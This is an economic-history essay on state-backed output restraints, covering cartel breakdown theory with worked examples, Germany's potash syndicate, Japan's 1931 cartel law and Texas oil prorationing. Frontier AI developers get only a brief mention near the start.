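# State-enforced output limits: oil prorationing, industry codes, crisis cartels and the proposals of AI developers

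## Why agreements to limit output break down, and what a state can add

An output restraint is a limit on how much, or how fast, competing firms produce. Firms that agree on one among themselves form a cartel, as do competitors that fix prices or divide up markets. Governments can also back an output restraint with law, as Germany, Japan and the United States did in the twentieth century through oil quotas, industry codes and licensed cartels. In the 2020s, some frontier developers (the companies that train the most capable AI models) began asking governments for binding limits on their own progress.

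Private agreements to limit output have two well-known weaknesses. Each member earns more if it secretly exceeds its share while the others hold back, and a firm that has not joined can sell as much as it likes at the price the members have propped up.

### What an output restraint has to do

The economists Levenstein and Suslow (2006), in *What Determines Cartel Success?*, a survey of empirical research on cartels, sort the difficulties under coordination, cheating and entry. A slightly finer list is more useful for comparing private cartels with state schemes. Whoever runs the restraint, a trade association or a ministry, has to:

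1. Set a total. Demand moves, so somebody also has to keep resetting it.
2. Divide the total among the firms. If their costs differ there may be no obvious split, and they haggle.
3. Detect cheating. Some cartels sell everything through a joint agency, so that no member can cut its price in secret. European cartonboard makers sent reports on orders, production and sales to Fides, a Swiss company, which returned the combined figures.
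4. Punish cheating, or at least correct it. In the citric acid cartel of the 1990s, a company that sold more than its quota had to buy acid the next year from a member that had sold less.
5. Deal with outsiders and new entrants, by inviting them in, shutting them out or fighting them. When merchant shipping cartels fought, they might halve their prices for three months on the routes the newcomer served.
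6. End. A private cartel often collapses before anyone has to think about this. A restraint with the law behind it can outlive the emergency that justified it, so it needs an expiry date or some test for stopping.

### A worked example

Suppose the price of a good is P = 100 − Q, where Q is total output, and each unit costs 10 to make. Two firms share the market. Their joint profit is highest when they make 45 units in total, which sell for 55 each and leave a margin of 45 per unit. With quotas of 22.5 units each, each firm earns 22.5 × 45 = 1,012.5.

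If one firm cheats while the other keeps to 22.5, the cheat's most profitable output is 33.75. Total output rises to 56.25, the price falls to 43.75, and the cheat earns 33.75 on each of its 33.75 units, or about 1,139. The other firm earns about 759. Both firms can work this out. If both drop the quota and each chooses its most profitable output given the other's, each produces 30 and earns 900, less than under the quota.

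Firms that will compete again next year have some reason to keep to their quotas. A firm that cheats gains about 127 once. If the quota then collapses for good, it loses 112.5 in every later period, so a reasonably patient firm should comply, but a desperate one may not. In *Breaking Up Is Hard to Do*, a statistical study of convicted international cartels, Levenstein and Suslow (2010) found that members close to bankruptcy were too impatient to maintain collusion. This is a problem for any scheme meant for an industry in crisis, because the firms that most want limits may be the least able to keep to them.

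A fine can deter producers from cheating even if they care little about future profits. If an inspector catches a cheat half the time, the expected penalty is half the fine, so the fine must exceed about 253 to outweigh the gain of 127. If the inspector catches only one cheat in ten, the fine must exceed about 1,266, which is more than the cheat's entire profit, so heavy fines are a poor substitute for good inspection.

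Now suppose a third firm with the same costs enters without joining the agreement. The two members still produce 45 between them, and the outsider's most profitable output is 22.5. The price drops to 32.5 and each member's profit falls to about 506. Three firms with no agreement would also produce 22.5 each and earn about 506, so the quota achieves nothing even though both members obey it. Deeper cuts don't help. If the members go down to 20 each, the outsider expands to 25 and each member's profit falls to 500.

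Binding the outsider too, so that all three firms produce 15 each, would solve the entry problem by restoring the old total of 45, and each firm would earn a profit of 675. But policing would be harder, because a firm that produced 30 while the other two kept to 15 would earn 900. The gain from cheating would rise from about 127 to 225, and the fine needed to deter a firm with a 50% chance of being caught would rise from about 253 to 450.

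### Why private cartels end

Levenstein and Suslow compared case studies of fifty cartel episodes in nineteen industries. Entry by outsiders was the primary cause of disruption in just over a third of the episodes. Bargaining problems ended about a quarter, and cheating ended only three. Yet much cartel theory has focused on deterring secret cheating since the economist George Stigler argued in 1964 that it was the main threat to cartels.

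Studies of larger samples attribute anywhere from 24 to 59 percent of cartel break-ups to "cheating and disagreement". Much of this apparent disagreement between studies comes from the category, which combines secret cheating with open quarrels over market shares. The exact proportions are still uncertain because none of the samples is random. They include only cartels that prosecutors caught or that left good records.

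The average cartel lifespan ranged from 3.7 to 10 years across the studies in the survey. Many cartels collapsed within a year, while a few lasted for decades.

The later study covers 81 cartels that American or European authorities convicted after 1990, with a median life of seven years. Antitrust action ended almost 80 percent of them, and cheating or the growth of outside producers ended about one-sixth. Levenstein and Suslow argue that economic troubles often lay behind the legal endings, because a member of a struggling cartel can report it in return for leniency. The French chemical company Rhône-Poulenc gave evidence about a cartel in methionine, a feed additive, which no longer had much effect on prices because Monsanto was expanding and refused to join. It did not mention a second cartel, in methylglucamine, whose two members held the whole world market.

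The vitamin B6 cartel shows how quickly outside producers can end an agreement. Chinese producers' share of the world market rose from 3 percent in 1991 to 48 percent in 1993, and by the first half of 1994 the cartel's members had decided to abandon it.

Cartels were significantly less likely to break up if they had a compensation scheme, a plan for settling up when actual sales differed from agreed shares, and more likely to break up if they retaliated against suspected cheats. This doesn't prove that retaliation causes breakups, since troubled cartels presumably have more reason to retaliate. But the pattern fits the citric acid arrangement better than it fits the textbook picture of a cartel held together by the threat of a price war.

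### Why courts stay out

Unlike parties to an ordinary supply contract, cartel members in the common-law countries mostly could not sue a member that broke their agreement. The American judge William Howard Taft explained in *United States v. Addyston Pipe & Steel Co*, an 1898 opinion on an association of pipe makers, that agreements that unreasonably restrained trade were "simply void" at common law. Judges would not enforce them, but they were not crimes and gave outsiders no claim for damages. In the United States, the Sherman Act of 1890 went further by making such agreements a misdemeanor and letting injured parties sue.

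In *McMullen v. Hoffman* (1899), the U.S. Supreme Court refused to help one conspirator collect his share of the profit from another because their contract was illegal. The two contractors, bidding for a pipeline in Portland, Oregon, had secretly agreed to share the profit and then filed separate bids of $465,722 and $514,664. Hoffman won with the lower bid, did the work and collected the money, and McMullen sued for his share. Under the Court's decision in *Continental Wall Paper Company v. Voight and Sons Company* (1909), even a customer that had bought goods from a cartel could avoid paying for them by pleading that the cartel was illegal.

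Outside the United States the law was often milder. According to Levenstein and Suslow, members of the older international cartels still generally assumed that their contracts were legal but unenforceable. They could meet openly and fine one another, but they had no third party to enforce the fines.

Taft also explained why courts should not decide how much restraint of competition is reasonable. The pipe makers had pleaded that unchecked competition would ruin them and that their prices were fair. Taft replied that a judge has no way to measure such a claim. When a man sells his bakery and promises not to open another next door, a judge can tell from the sale how much protection the buyer needs. But if the only purpose of a contract is to reduce competition, nothing in it shows how much reduction is right, and judges who try to decide have "set sail on a sea of doubt". A government that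 sponsors an output limit gives someone that same decision to make.

### Permission, compulsion and guidance

State help comes in three kinds, which real schemes often combine. Permission exempts firms from competition law, so they can agree to limit output without being prosecuted. In the United States this is usually called an antitrust waiver. Compulsion legally requires every firm in the industry to comply, whether or not it wanted the limit. A cartel that the state orders firms to join or obey is called a compulsory cartel. Administrative guidance is a ministry's request that has no direct legal force, though the ministry could use its other powers against firms that refuse.

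| Task | Permission | Compulsion | Guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set a total | Firms can negotiate one openly | Officials can fix it | The ministry suggests a figure |
| Divide it | Firms can still deadlock | Officials can impose shares | The ministry can broker a split |
| Detect cheating | Members can swap sales figures openly | Inspectors can demand records | Depends on firms reporting honestly |
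| Punish it | Members' own penalties, which courts may not enforce | Fines or loss of a licence | The ministry can withhold favours |
| Deal with outsiders | No help | Binds them, inside the country's borders | Works on firms that need the ministry |
| End | The permit can expire | The law must lapse or change | The ministry can stop asking |

Legal permission helps least with the third firm, the most fragile part of the worked example. Figures on how long cartels last are consistent with this. American export associations had a legal exemption, and their median life was 5.3 years in one study that Levenstein and Suslow report. Cartels that the US Justice Department prosecuted between 1955 and 1997 had no exemption and lasted 5.4 years on average. Japanese export cartels, which were legal and had the state's active support, averaged ten years. The comparison is loose because it spans different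 countries and industries, and a long life doesn't show that a cartel had much effect on prices.

A state can impose limits on firms that never joined a cartel, and it can provide the enforcement that private cartels lack. American railroads formed several pools in the late nineteenth century to divide traffic among themselves, but each broke down because new railroads entered or members secretly cheated. Some historians argue that these failures led to the creation of the Interstate Commerce Commission, the federal railroad regulator, because it could use state power to do what the railroads' voluntary agreements could not.

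Compulsion has limits, though. A national law could not have ordered Chinese vitamin makers to cut production. A government in that position also needs a barrier at the border, and cartels have sought such barriers. Citric acid producers, for example, turned to antidumping protection, which puts duties on cheap imports. Weak state help can fail even at home. Nineteenth-century American salt producers had help from some state regulators, but every one of their arrangements collapsed within a year or two because new producers could enter so easily. Firms under compulsion also still quarrel over their shares, but they now argue over what a government official should decide.

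Guidance is the hardest of the three for outsiders to assess. When a ministry also issues import licences, a firm that needs one may treat the ministry's request as an order, while other firms may ignore it.

### Profit and harm to others

Firms generally want a limit on output because it raises profit. A government may want one because production harms people who neither make nor buy the good, such as neighbours who breathe the smoke. The same limit can serve both purposes, and its size may not show which purpose motivated it.

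Suppose each unit of output in the two-firm example does 45 worth of damage to the neighbours. The best output for everyone taken together is then where the price just covers production cost plus damage, which is 10 + 45 = 55. The price is 55 at an output of 45, the same total a profit-maximizing cartel would choose. If the damage is only 20 a unit, the best total rises to 70, but two competing firms make only 60 even without an agreement. A quota that cut output further would still reduce the damage, but buyers would lose more than the neighbours gained.

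At an output of 45, the gap between price and production cost is worth 2,025 in total. The firms keep this money if the state gives the quotas away, but the treasury could take much of it by selling them. So even a firm that sincerely worries about the smoke has a reason to prefer free quotas.

The case for a limit can depend on whether the damage is nearer 45 or 20, and the firms often know more about that than the officials do. Regulatory capture occurs when regulation comes to serve the regulated firms rather than the public. It can happen without bribery, because a regulator may depend on the industry for information and hear from it far more often than from anyone else. Economists later built a general theory of regulation around this tendency.

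## Germany and Japan compel firms to join cartels, 1910–1936

In May 1910 Germany's parliament limited how much potash each of the country's mines could sell. Farmers use potash, a group of potassium salts, as fertilizer, and the United States got almost all of its supply from Europe.

### Potash, 1909–1913

The potash mines had been trying to limit output by themselves for thirty years. Four first agreed to regulate it together in 1879, and in 1888 seven formed a syndicate, a cartel that sells its members' goods through a joint agency. *Wachstum erleben*, a history of the industry by the potash company K+S, lists two state-owned mines among the founders, so public treasuries were earning money from the cartel long before the national government regulated it.

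The potash syndicate's contract was due to expire at the end of 1909, and talks on renewing it collapsed on the night of 30 June. That night the Schmidtmann group, with mines at Aschersleben and Sollstedt, sold potash to American buyers. A week later every member signed a new contract for only one year, except those two mines and one other. Aschersleben had been one of the syndicate's seven founders.

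The dispute soon reached the Reichstag, the national parliament. The index to its official record, the Reichstagsprotokolle, lists debates on the failed talks, the American contracts, foreign purchases of German mines and the conduct of the Prussian treasury. Aschersleben's shareholders were also uneasy. The agenda for a meeting in April 1910 covered whether the company should honour the American contracts, sue its directors and remove two Schmidtmanns from its supervisory board.

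The law of 25 May 1910 limited each potash mine's sales, fixed prices and taxed sales above the quota. The Werra-Kalibergbau-Museum's catalogue entry for that year's volume of statutes, *Reichsgesetzblatt 1910*, describes the result as a compulsory syndicate. Mines now had much less to gain from staying outside the syndicate, and in July its members renewed it for fifteen years. American firms buying under the old contracts paid heavy penalties until they settled with the syndicate in May 1911, according to a cable in the New Zealand Times' *Potash Dispute Settled* (1911).

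The industry grew under the quotas. The syndicate's mines produced about 6.9 million tonnes of raw salts in 1909 and 11.6 million in 1913. Sales rose from about 160 million marks in 1911 to 191 million in 1913, or roughly 16.5 marks per tonne mined in both years. The law therefore divided a growing trade at steady prices. It is hard to tell from these figures how much lower prices would have been without the law.

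But the quota rules gave owners a reason to sink shafts that the industry didn't need, because a new shaft could get its own quota. Suppose ten owners have one shaft each, the permitted total is 110 units a year, and each unit earns a margin of 10. Each owner sells 11 units and earns 110. If one owner sinks a second shaft and officials divide the total equally among the eleven shafts, that owner sells 20 units and earns 200, while the other nine earn 100 each. Total sales haven't changed, but the owner gains as long as the new shaft costs less than 90 a year. If all ten owners sink a second shaft, each sells 11 units again and has an extra shaft to pay for.

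Potash sales were growing quickly, so some of the new German shafts would probably have been worth sinking anyway. But the incentive did not depend on growth, and oil producers in Texas later drilled extra wells when regulators gave each well a quota.

### German cartels under public control

After the revolution of 1918–19, the new German republic gave workers and officials a say in running the potash industry. The online museum catalogue museum-digital describes a council of eight workers' representatives, five employers' representatives and fourteen government appointees. The council set prices and wages, leaving the syndicate to carry out its decisions and sell the potash.

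Employers held only five of the 27 seats, which on paper made capture by the mine owners difficult. But workers and owners could still agree on higher wages and pass the cost on to buyers, so much depended on the fourteen government appointees.

Coal got a similar organisation in 1919, when the Rhenish-Westphalian Coal Syndicate became a public body. According to Wikipedia's *Compulsory cartel*, customers, workers, traders and officials were part of the structure that controlled it.

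Most other German cartels remained private contracts, but unlike American cartel agreements, they could be enforced in court. The Reichsgericht, Germany's highest court, had accepted cartel agreements as legal in 1897. The Cartel Ordinance of 1923 kept them enforceable and added supervision to prevent abuse. The economics minister could act against unfair prices, and a member could leave without the usual notice if it had a serious reason, such as an unfair restriction on its output.

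A cartel had two weeks to challenge a member's departure in the new Cartel Court. The court had five members, and its decisions were final. *The Antitrust Court of the Weimar Republic* places it between a civil court, an administrative court and a government authority. In practice, the right to leave became the most important part of the ordinance. Ministers rarely used their power over prices, and the first two cases concerned a tile syndicate in Halle and a group of coal merchants in Lübeck. The threat of action may have restrained other cartels, but this is hard to measure.

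During the Depression, an emergency decree of July 1930 gave German officials new powers against price agreements they considered uneconomic. But at around the same time, sugar, potato starch and dairy producers had compulsory cartels.

The Compulsory Cartel Act of July 1933 allowed the economics minister in Hitler's government to force outside firms to join a cartel and to forbid firms to build new capacity. According to *The Dynamics of German Cartels and Patents II*, an older legal study that reappeared online in 2025, supporters of stronger cartels based their case mainly on how far German industry had already organised itself since 1920.

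In November 1934 the German government banned price agreements that lacked a price commissioner's permission, so industry was not free to set prices as it liked. *De-Nazifying by De-Cartelizing* (Crane, 2023) describes how cartels that had multiplied under the Weimar Republic later served as the economic infrastructure of the Third Reich. West Germany's post-war law permitted some cartels but did not order firms to join them.

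### Japan's law of 1931

According to Ohata and Kurosawa, in *Policy transfer and its limits*, Japanese officials had studied the German potash cartel, British coal and Norway's register of cartels. Japan also had its own precedents. From 1884 a local trade association could become compulsory once it covered 75 percent of the businesses in its region, though these associations mainly improved and inspected local products. A 1925 law for small exporters let associations with two-thirds of a region's businesses control those that had not joined.

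The Important Industries Control Law of 1931 applied the idea to large national industries. It took effect in August 1931 for five years and eventually covered 24 industries, including cotton spinning, cement, beer and coal, as JACAR's *Law Concerning the Control of Important Industries*, an entry in a Japanese archive's glossary, records. It worked like this:

1. Firms in a designated industry had to report any cartel agreement that covered at least half of the industry's firms.
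2. Two-thirds of the members could ask the minister to enforce the agreement.
3. If a control committee approved, the minister could order members and outsiders alike to obey it.
4. With the committee's approval, the minister could also change or cancel an agreement that harmed the public.

Unlike Germany after 1933, Japan did not force firms to join cartels, but it could require outsiders to follow a cartel's rules on output or prices.

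This description of the second step follows Hirasawa (平沢), whose 1988 study *重要産業統制法の成立とその歴史的意義* examines how the law came about. Ohata and Kurosawa describe the test as two-thirds of all the firms in the industry, rather than two-thirds of those in the agreement. In an industry of 30 firms, Hirasawa's version lets 15 firms make an agreement and any ten of them ask the minister to impose it on everyone, while Ohata and Kurosawa's version requires 20. Hirasawa worked from the drafting committee's minutes, so his account is probably more reliable.

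Each cartel member had one vote, whatever its size, a rule that large firms had fought. The first government draft would have put small workshops and large industries under one law, and Mitsubishi called a special meeting in November 1930 to consider the effect on its companies. Two Mitsubishi men on the drafting committee then submitted a rival plan. It would have let each cartel choose its own voting method and covered only industries that needed the state's help, so the strongest cartels would have escaped supervision.

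The final law adopted much of the Mitsubishi plan. The state could not, for instance, dictate the contents of an agreement or create a cartel where none existed. But officials kept one vote per firm, made strong cartels eligible for supervision and added a power to inspect firms' business. When one of the Mitsubishi men objected again to the voting rule, officials replied that weighting votes by output was technically impossible, but they introduced such weighting when they revised the law in 1936. Hirasawa concludes that the technical problem was an excuse and that the government wanted to protect small firms because their collapse would have put many people out of work.

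Five large companies produced 90 percent of the copper output and had their own cartel, while small mine owners remained outside. The law offered the state's help against outsiders, but the five lobbied against coming under it because the small mines might use it to demand entry to the cartel and then outvote them.

### What ministers did with the power

The carbide and sulphuric acid cartels wanted the government to bind outsiders, but it deliberately preserved competition between members and outsiders. It did intervene in the cement industry. Officials also continued to arrange agreements informally, although the final law omitted the clause on mediation. For example, they helped paperboard makers reach an agreement, an early case of administrative guidance.

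The cotton spinners' cartel was strong enough to manage without help, and they opposed being covered by the law because the minister could then change their agreements. The weavers who bought their yarn wanted the spinners covered for the same reason. The government sided with the weavers. Hirasawa's *昭和恐慌期における重要産業統制法の分析視角*, a review of rival interpretations of the law, reports that officials then publicly threatened to order changes if the spinners refused to relax their output cuts. After an official inquiry did not support the weavers' complaints that yarn was scarce and expensive, the government left the cuts alone.

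There is little evidence on output and prices. Ohata and Kurosawa consider the law's effect on industrial organisation debatable, because every cartel it authorised except cement had already been influential. They think it did little more than strengthen existing cartels against outsiders. JACAR credits it with some success in keeping prices fair for consumers. As recovery pushed prices up after 1933, officials warned the paper, sugar and beer cartels, which became more hesitant to raise prices or restrict output. However, the leading firms in such industries also wanted low prices, to increase demand and discourage newcomers, so the warnings may not fully explain this hesitancy.

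Historians also disagree about the law's purpose. Takase Masao reads it as support for big business. Miyajima Hideaki sees officials trying to make industry more efficient through "fair" prices based on an average firm's costs, which would drive out the weakest firms. Hirasawa reads it as an emergency rescue that included small firms. The voting rule supports his reading, since a government that wanted to eliminate small firms would have been unlikely to choose it.

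Hirasawa also doubts that anyone could have calculated a fair price. When the government set out to guide the price of ammonium sulphate fertilizer, the agriculture ministry wanted a low price for farmers, while the commerce ministry wanted one high enough to keep the weakest producers in business. Taft had warned American judges about trying to decide what price is fair, and the Japanese ministries had no better way to decide than the judges did.

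### Outsiders and new plant

Germany could impose a quota on the Schmidtmann mines but not on Spanish ones. Time's *Mining*, a report from the mid-1930s, describes Spanish producers undercutting the European potash cartel in 1933 and 1934. By then the United States, the market at stake in the Schmidtmann dispute, was producing 52 percent of the potash it used.

Japan had a similar problem in cement. New companies entered the industry, and existing ones built more plant even though much of their capacity was idle. The law did not apply in Korea, then a Japanese colony, so firms outside the cartel could expand there as well. Competition grew despite the government's attempt to restrain it. Cement makers may have been building to strengthen their claim to a future quota, or because they expected the cartel to hold prices up. In either case, requiring firms to obey their current quotas did not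 stop them from adding capacity.

Rudolf Callmann, quoted in *Cartel Control*, a 1946 *Yale Law Journal* article, described cartels as a way to correct the usual tendency of capacity to exceed demand. Quotas can make that tendency worse if they reward firms for building, but they don't have to reward sales above the limit. *1930年代における送炭調節の展開（2）* (Kitazawa 北澤, 2006) describes how Japan's coal producers divided their permitted shipments in 1936. Each member's share depended on both its planned and its actual shipments in an earlier period, but actual shipments counted only up to the plan. A member that had planned to ship 100 units got credit for 100 if it shipped 120, and for 80 if it shipped 80. This removed the reward for overshipping, though a member still had a reason to ask for a high planned figure.

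When Japan's government renewed the law in 1936, it extended the law to Korea and required firms in designated industries to get a permit before they built or expanded a plant. JACAR judges that this somewhat restrained new entry. A newcomer with money and a better process needed an official's permission to build a plant, while established firms already had theirs.

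## Texas turns voluntary oil limits into enforced quotas, 1927–1935

Unlike potash in a German mine, oil left in the ground one year might not be there the next, because several landowners often share one reservoir, and oil can flow from under one owner's land to a neighbour's well. In the late 1920s producers in Texas and Oklahoma turned to prorationing, which means dividing a permitted total of oil output among fields and wells. A well or field's allowable is the amount a regulator lets it produce in a period. In Texas the regulator was the Railroad Commission, a state agency that began by controlling railway rates and later took on oil and gas.

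### The rule of capture

Under the rule of capture, whoever brings oil up through a well on their own land owns it, even if it came from under someone else's land. The U.S. Supreme Court explained in *Champlin Refining Co. v. Corporation Commission* (1932), an Oklahoma case, that landowners had a right to take what they could from the common pool, subject to reasonable state regulation, but did not have absolute title to the oil beneath them.

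Oil in a reservoir usually lies between a layer of gas and a layer of water, under pressure that pushes it up any well that reaches it. A new well draws oil from the surrounding rock. Fast production uses up the pressure, brings up more gas and water with the oil, and leaves behind pockets of oil that are expensive or impossible to recover.

Suppose two owners share a reservoir. If both produce slowly, each recovers 40 units. If both produce fast, half of that oil stays underground and each recovers 20. If only one produces fast, that owner gets 50 and the other gets 10. Each owner recovers more by producing fast, whatever the other does, so both produce fast and together lose 40 units. A limit on output would leave both owners better off and, unlike an ordinary cartel, eventually give buyers more oil too.

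The Federal Oil Conservation Board, which President Coolidge appointed in 1924, estimated that competing producers recovered only 20 to 25 percent of the oil in a reservoir, while controlled production could recover 85 to 90 percent. *Contractual Responses to the Common Pool* (Libecap and Wiggins, 1984), an economic study of agreements in five oil fields, cites these estimates and describes the cost of competitive drilling at the Hendrick field in West Texas. Firms there drilled one well for every 10 acres at $57,000 per well, though one for every 80 acres would have drained the field quickly. They therefore spent about $400,000 on unnecessary wells for every 80 acres. They also spent $3.8 million doubling their surface storage in the first five months of 1928.

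### Physical waste and economic waste

Physical waste is oil or gas that nobody will ever use, because it stays trapped underground or leaks, burns or evaporates at the surface. "Economic waste" was the industry's term for the income producers lose when a glut pushes the price down. Physical waste makes the whole country poorer. A low price costs sellers money but saves buyers the same amount on every barrel they would have bought anyway, so a limit meant to keep the price up has to be justified in the same way as any other cartel.

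Preventing waste and supporting the price were hard to separate in practice. Oklahoma producers who could not find buyers had stored their surplus in surface tanks, where seepage, rain, fire and evaporation destroyed much of it. Limiting output to what buyers would take prevented some of this loss and also held up the price. Oklahoma's 1915 law covered both purposes by counting production beyond "reasonable market demands" as waste. Texas law, as amended in 1929, required the Railroad Commission to prevent waste but excluded economic waste.

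Changes in import policy give some idea of which purpose mattered more. In 1926 the Federal Oil Conservation Board feared a shortage and urged American companies to acquire oil fields abroad. By 1932 it was proposing a tariff or partial embargo on foreign oil, and Congress passed a tariff that June. Marshall and Meyers point out in their 1933 law review article, *Legal Planning of Petroleum Production*, that a country worried about running out of oil should buy as much cheap foreign oil as it can.

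### Voluntary quotas at Yates

In 1927, two months after the discovery of Yates, a large field in West Texas, its producers agreed on how far apart to drill, how much to produce and each firm's share. Only six firms had completed wells, and one of them, Mid-Kansas, owned 71 percent of them. The firms first based quotas on the number of wells, but this encouraged everyone to drill, so they switched to productive acreage. They hired an umpire to check compliance and settle disputes. In October 1928 tests put the field's potential at 4 million barrels a day, a rate it could not have kept up for long, while the firms were holding output below 150,000.

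In May 1928 the Railroad Commission intervened at Hendrick because the eighteen firms there could not agree. The Yates producers then asked it to enforce their contract too, even though the contract was working. According to Libecap and Wiggins, the Yates producers feared antitrust prosecution.

State enforcement protected the firms but made the quotas worse. Simms, a small firm, had opposed quotas based on acreage because its well-placed wells gave it 9 percent of the field's potential output on 6 percent of the land. The official formula based half of each quota on wells, and firms immediately drilled 51 more wells for $750,000.

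### East Texas and the MacMillan case

The Commission began statewide prorationing in August 1930. Its orders relied largely on agreements that producers had already made, field by field. In October drillers discovered the East Texas field, the largest in the country, covering about 120,000 acres. The oil was only 3,500 feet down, a well cost about $26,000, and small landowners held much of the surface. By March 1931, 147 firms owned wells or were drilling them.

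The new oil reached the market during the Depression. At the end of July 1931, the average posted price (the price large buyers publicly offered) for a standard grade of mid-continent crude was 18 cents a barrel. The Commission had ordered limits in East Texas in April. Alfred MacMillan, whose wells there could produce 50,000 barrels a day, had sued because he was allowed only 1,455.

Three federal judges in the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Texas ruled for him on 28 July in *MacMillan v. Railroad Commission of Texas* (1931). They found that the Commission had "covertly" based the limit on market demand while claiming to prevent physical waste. It had not tested how fast the wells could safely produce before it set the allowable. Its chief oil supervisor had also written to companies that bought and transported East Texas oil, asking them to refuse oil produced outside the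 order. The judges concluded that any physical saving was accidental. Since Texas law excluded economic waste, the Commission had no power to issue the order. The judges did not decide whether the legislature could give it that power.

Other evidence supports their reading. At a Commission hearing that March, Robert Penn of the Oil States Advisory Committee, which the governors of oil states had set up, testified that the committee had not discussed price because its lawyers had said it could concern itself only with conservation. Governor Ross Sterling was more direct that summer, telling the legislators he had called into special session that "you would not be here if oil was selling at $1.00" or more.

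A Texas appeals court disagreed with the MacMillan judges in 1932. It held that the Commission could consider market conditions if they had a reasonable connection to physical waste, and that any effect on price was incidental.

### Troops in the oil field

The legislature responded to the MacMillan ruling in August 1931 with an act that expressly allowed prorationing to prevent physical waste and forbade limiting output to market demand. The Commission needed time to hold hearings under the act. Meanwhile, by one unofficial count, East Texas was producing a million barrels a day.

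On 16 August Sterling declared martial law in the field and sent the National Guard to shut every well. Governor Murray of Oklahoma had closed his state's largest fields in the same way two weeks earlier. East Texas reopened in September under a Commission order that allowed each well 225 barrels a day, and by 10 October the Commission had cut this to 165.

A producer named Constantin sued, claiming that his wells could each produce 5,000 barrels a day without physical waste. At the end of October a federal judge temporarily barred the Commission from holding him below that figure. Sterling then had the troops enforce the limit and lowered it to 100 barrels by December. He and his general testified that they were not trying to raise prices, but believed a "warlike riot" would follow if the field produced more than about 400,000 barrels a day.

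In *Sterling v. Constantin* (1932), the U.S. Supreme Court accepted the trial judges' finding that there had been no riot or insurrection and that the civil courts had stayed open. It held that judges could examine whether an emergency existed even if a governor had declared one, and it upheld an injunction against the military limits on oil production. *Time*'s report on the ruling, *Business*, nevertheless credited Sterling and Murray with raising the price of crude from about 10 cents a barrel to more than a dollar.

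Constantin gained little from his lower-court victory in February 1932, because the Commission took over from the troops and kept cutting quotas. He sued again, and that October the judges again found that the Commission had really been limiting supply to market demand. The legislature quickly met in another special session and in November made market demand a lawful basis for prorationing. By December, Constantin's allowable was 37 barrels a well, less than a quarter of what it had been when he first sued. Marshall and Meyers note that the new law barely changed the quotas, which suggests that the Commission had been using market demand all along.

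### What the Supreme Court allowed in Oklahoma

Texas legislators had good reason to expect a market-demand law to survive, because the Supreme Court had upheld Oklahoma's earlier in 1932, in the Champlin case. The Champlin company owned a refinery and could use everything its wells produced, but Oklahoma's orders held its Oklahoma City wells to about 6 percent of their potential. The Court reasoned that opening the wells fully would waste gas pressure and force Champlin's neighbours to produce faster to protect their own oil, and that neighbours without buyers would lose some of that oil in surface storage.

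The Court also accepted a finding that the orders had not affected the price, partly because crude had fallen from more than $2 a barrel to 35 cents while they were in force. The fall in price is weak evidence, since the price might have fallen further without the orders. But the argument about pressure and drainage did not depend on that finding.

Producers paid the salary of the umpire who supervised prorationing in Oklahoma through voluntary contributions, because the state had set aside no money for the job. Committees of producers helped him without pay. The Court found no sign of favouritism and let the arrangement stand. Oklahoma therefore depended on the industry both for information about the wells and for the wages of the man who checked it, and such dependence can lead to regulatory capture.

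The Court struck down one part of Oklahoma's law, a penalty that let the state seize the wells of anyone who committed "waste", because producers could not tell in advance what the word covered. Regulators therefore had to set a definite limit before they could punish overproduction.

### Why some fields could agree

Libecap and Wiggins studied the five largest fields discovered in Texas and Oklahoma between 1926 and 1935. They used trade weeklies to work out who owned the wells, how soon the firms reached an agreement and whether they obeyed it. To measure concentration in each field, they squared each firm's share of the field's wells, added the squares and divided 1 by the total. The result is the number of equal-sized firms that would give the same concentration. For example, if one firm owns 70 percent of the wells and three own 10 percent each, the squares add up to 0.52 and the field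 counts as having 1.9 equal-sized firms.

| Field | Equivalent number of equal firms | Private agreement | What secured compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yates | 1.9 | Within two months | The private agreement |
| Oklahoma City | 5.0 | Within a month | The private agreement at first, then state orders |
| Hendrick | 10.0 | None completed | State orders |
| Seminole | 14.0 | None completed | State orders |
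| East Texas | 64.6 | None completed | Troops in 1931, federal controls in 1933 |

They conclude that private agreements could work only with the equivalent of fewer than about 5 equal-sized firms, and that state enforcement worked with about 10 to 12. Other explanations fit less well. For instance, Yates and East Texas were the two cheapest fields to drill but had opposite results.

Five fields are too few to locate the point at which state enforcement stops working, though. None of them falls between 14 and 65, so the point could be anywhere in between. East Texas also faced a price collapse and a series of court defeats that the older fields had escaped in their first years.

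In December 1928, a few large firms agreed to restrict drilling in the Oklahoma City field. But the field extended under the city, where small firms could lease town lots, and in 1929 the larger operators asked the state to step in. Another 57 firms arrived between December 1929 and February 1932, most of them with fewer than five wells, and violations increased.

### Who wanted the quotas

Large firms generally wanted quotas and small ones resisted them. A firm that owns most of a field bears most of the loss when pressure falls, while a firm on a small plot can draw in its neighbours' oil. In East Texas, seven firms with 94 acres between them were producing 50,000 barrels a day, or about 500 barrels an acre, while the field averaged 10 barrels an acre.

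Twenty Seminole producers met in May 1927 to consider limits on drilling. The sixteen in favour owned 73 percent of the field's 447 wells, while three of the four opponents had two wells between them. More than fifty East Texas firms appear in reports of lawsuits against the quotas or on lists of violators from 1931 to 1933, but only one was among the field's 24 largest. The two largest firms, Humble and Gulf, tried to enforce the quotas themselves by paying more to producers that complied and refusing to buy oil produced above the quota.

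Access to pipelines mattered as well as size. In Oklahoma City, 36 of the 53 leaseholders had no pipeline or refinery of their own. If neighbours with pipelines produced freely, these firms had to produce too, even without a buyer, or lose oil to their neighbours' wells. A small producer in this position could gain from a rule that made everyone cut back in proportion. Champlin, which fought the rule, had about 470 miles of pipeline.

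### Quotas that paid firms to drill

The Commission's first East Texas limits gave the same allowable to each unit of 20 or 40 acres, regardless of how many wells it had. The September 1931 order instead gave an allowable to each well. Libecap and Wiggins explain per-well quotas as a concession to small firms, which could increase their share by drilling more wells. German potash owners had sunk extra shafts to increase their share too.

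East Texas producers drilled an average of 110 wells a week for the next year and a half. The Commission had to keep cutting the allowable per well to hold the field's total down, so each firm had to drill more to keep its share. By February 1933 the large firms had one well for every 14 acres and the smaller ones one for every 9. Pumping wells had a special allowable of 40 barrels, which by then was more than a free-flowing well was allowed, so some firms spent $3,500 a well on pumps they didn't need.

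A U.S. House committee later reported that the quota rules had contributed to the drilling of 23,000 unnecessary wells in East Texas. At $26,000 each, these would have cost about $600 million. Engineers told the committee that 3,000 wells could have drained the whole field.

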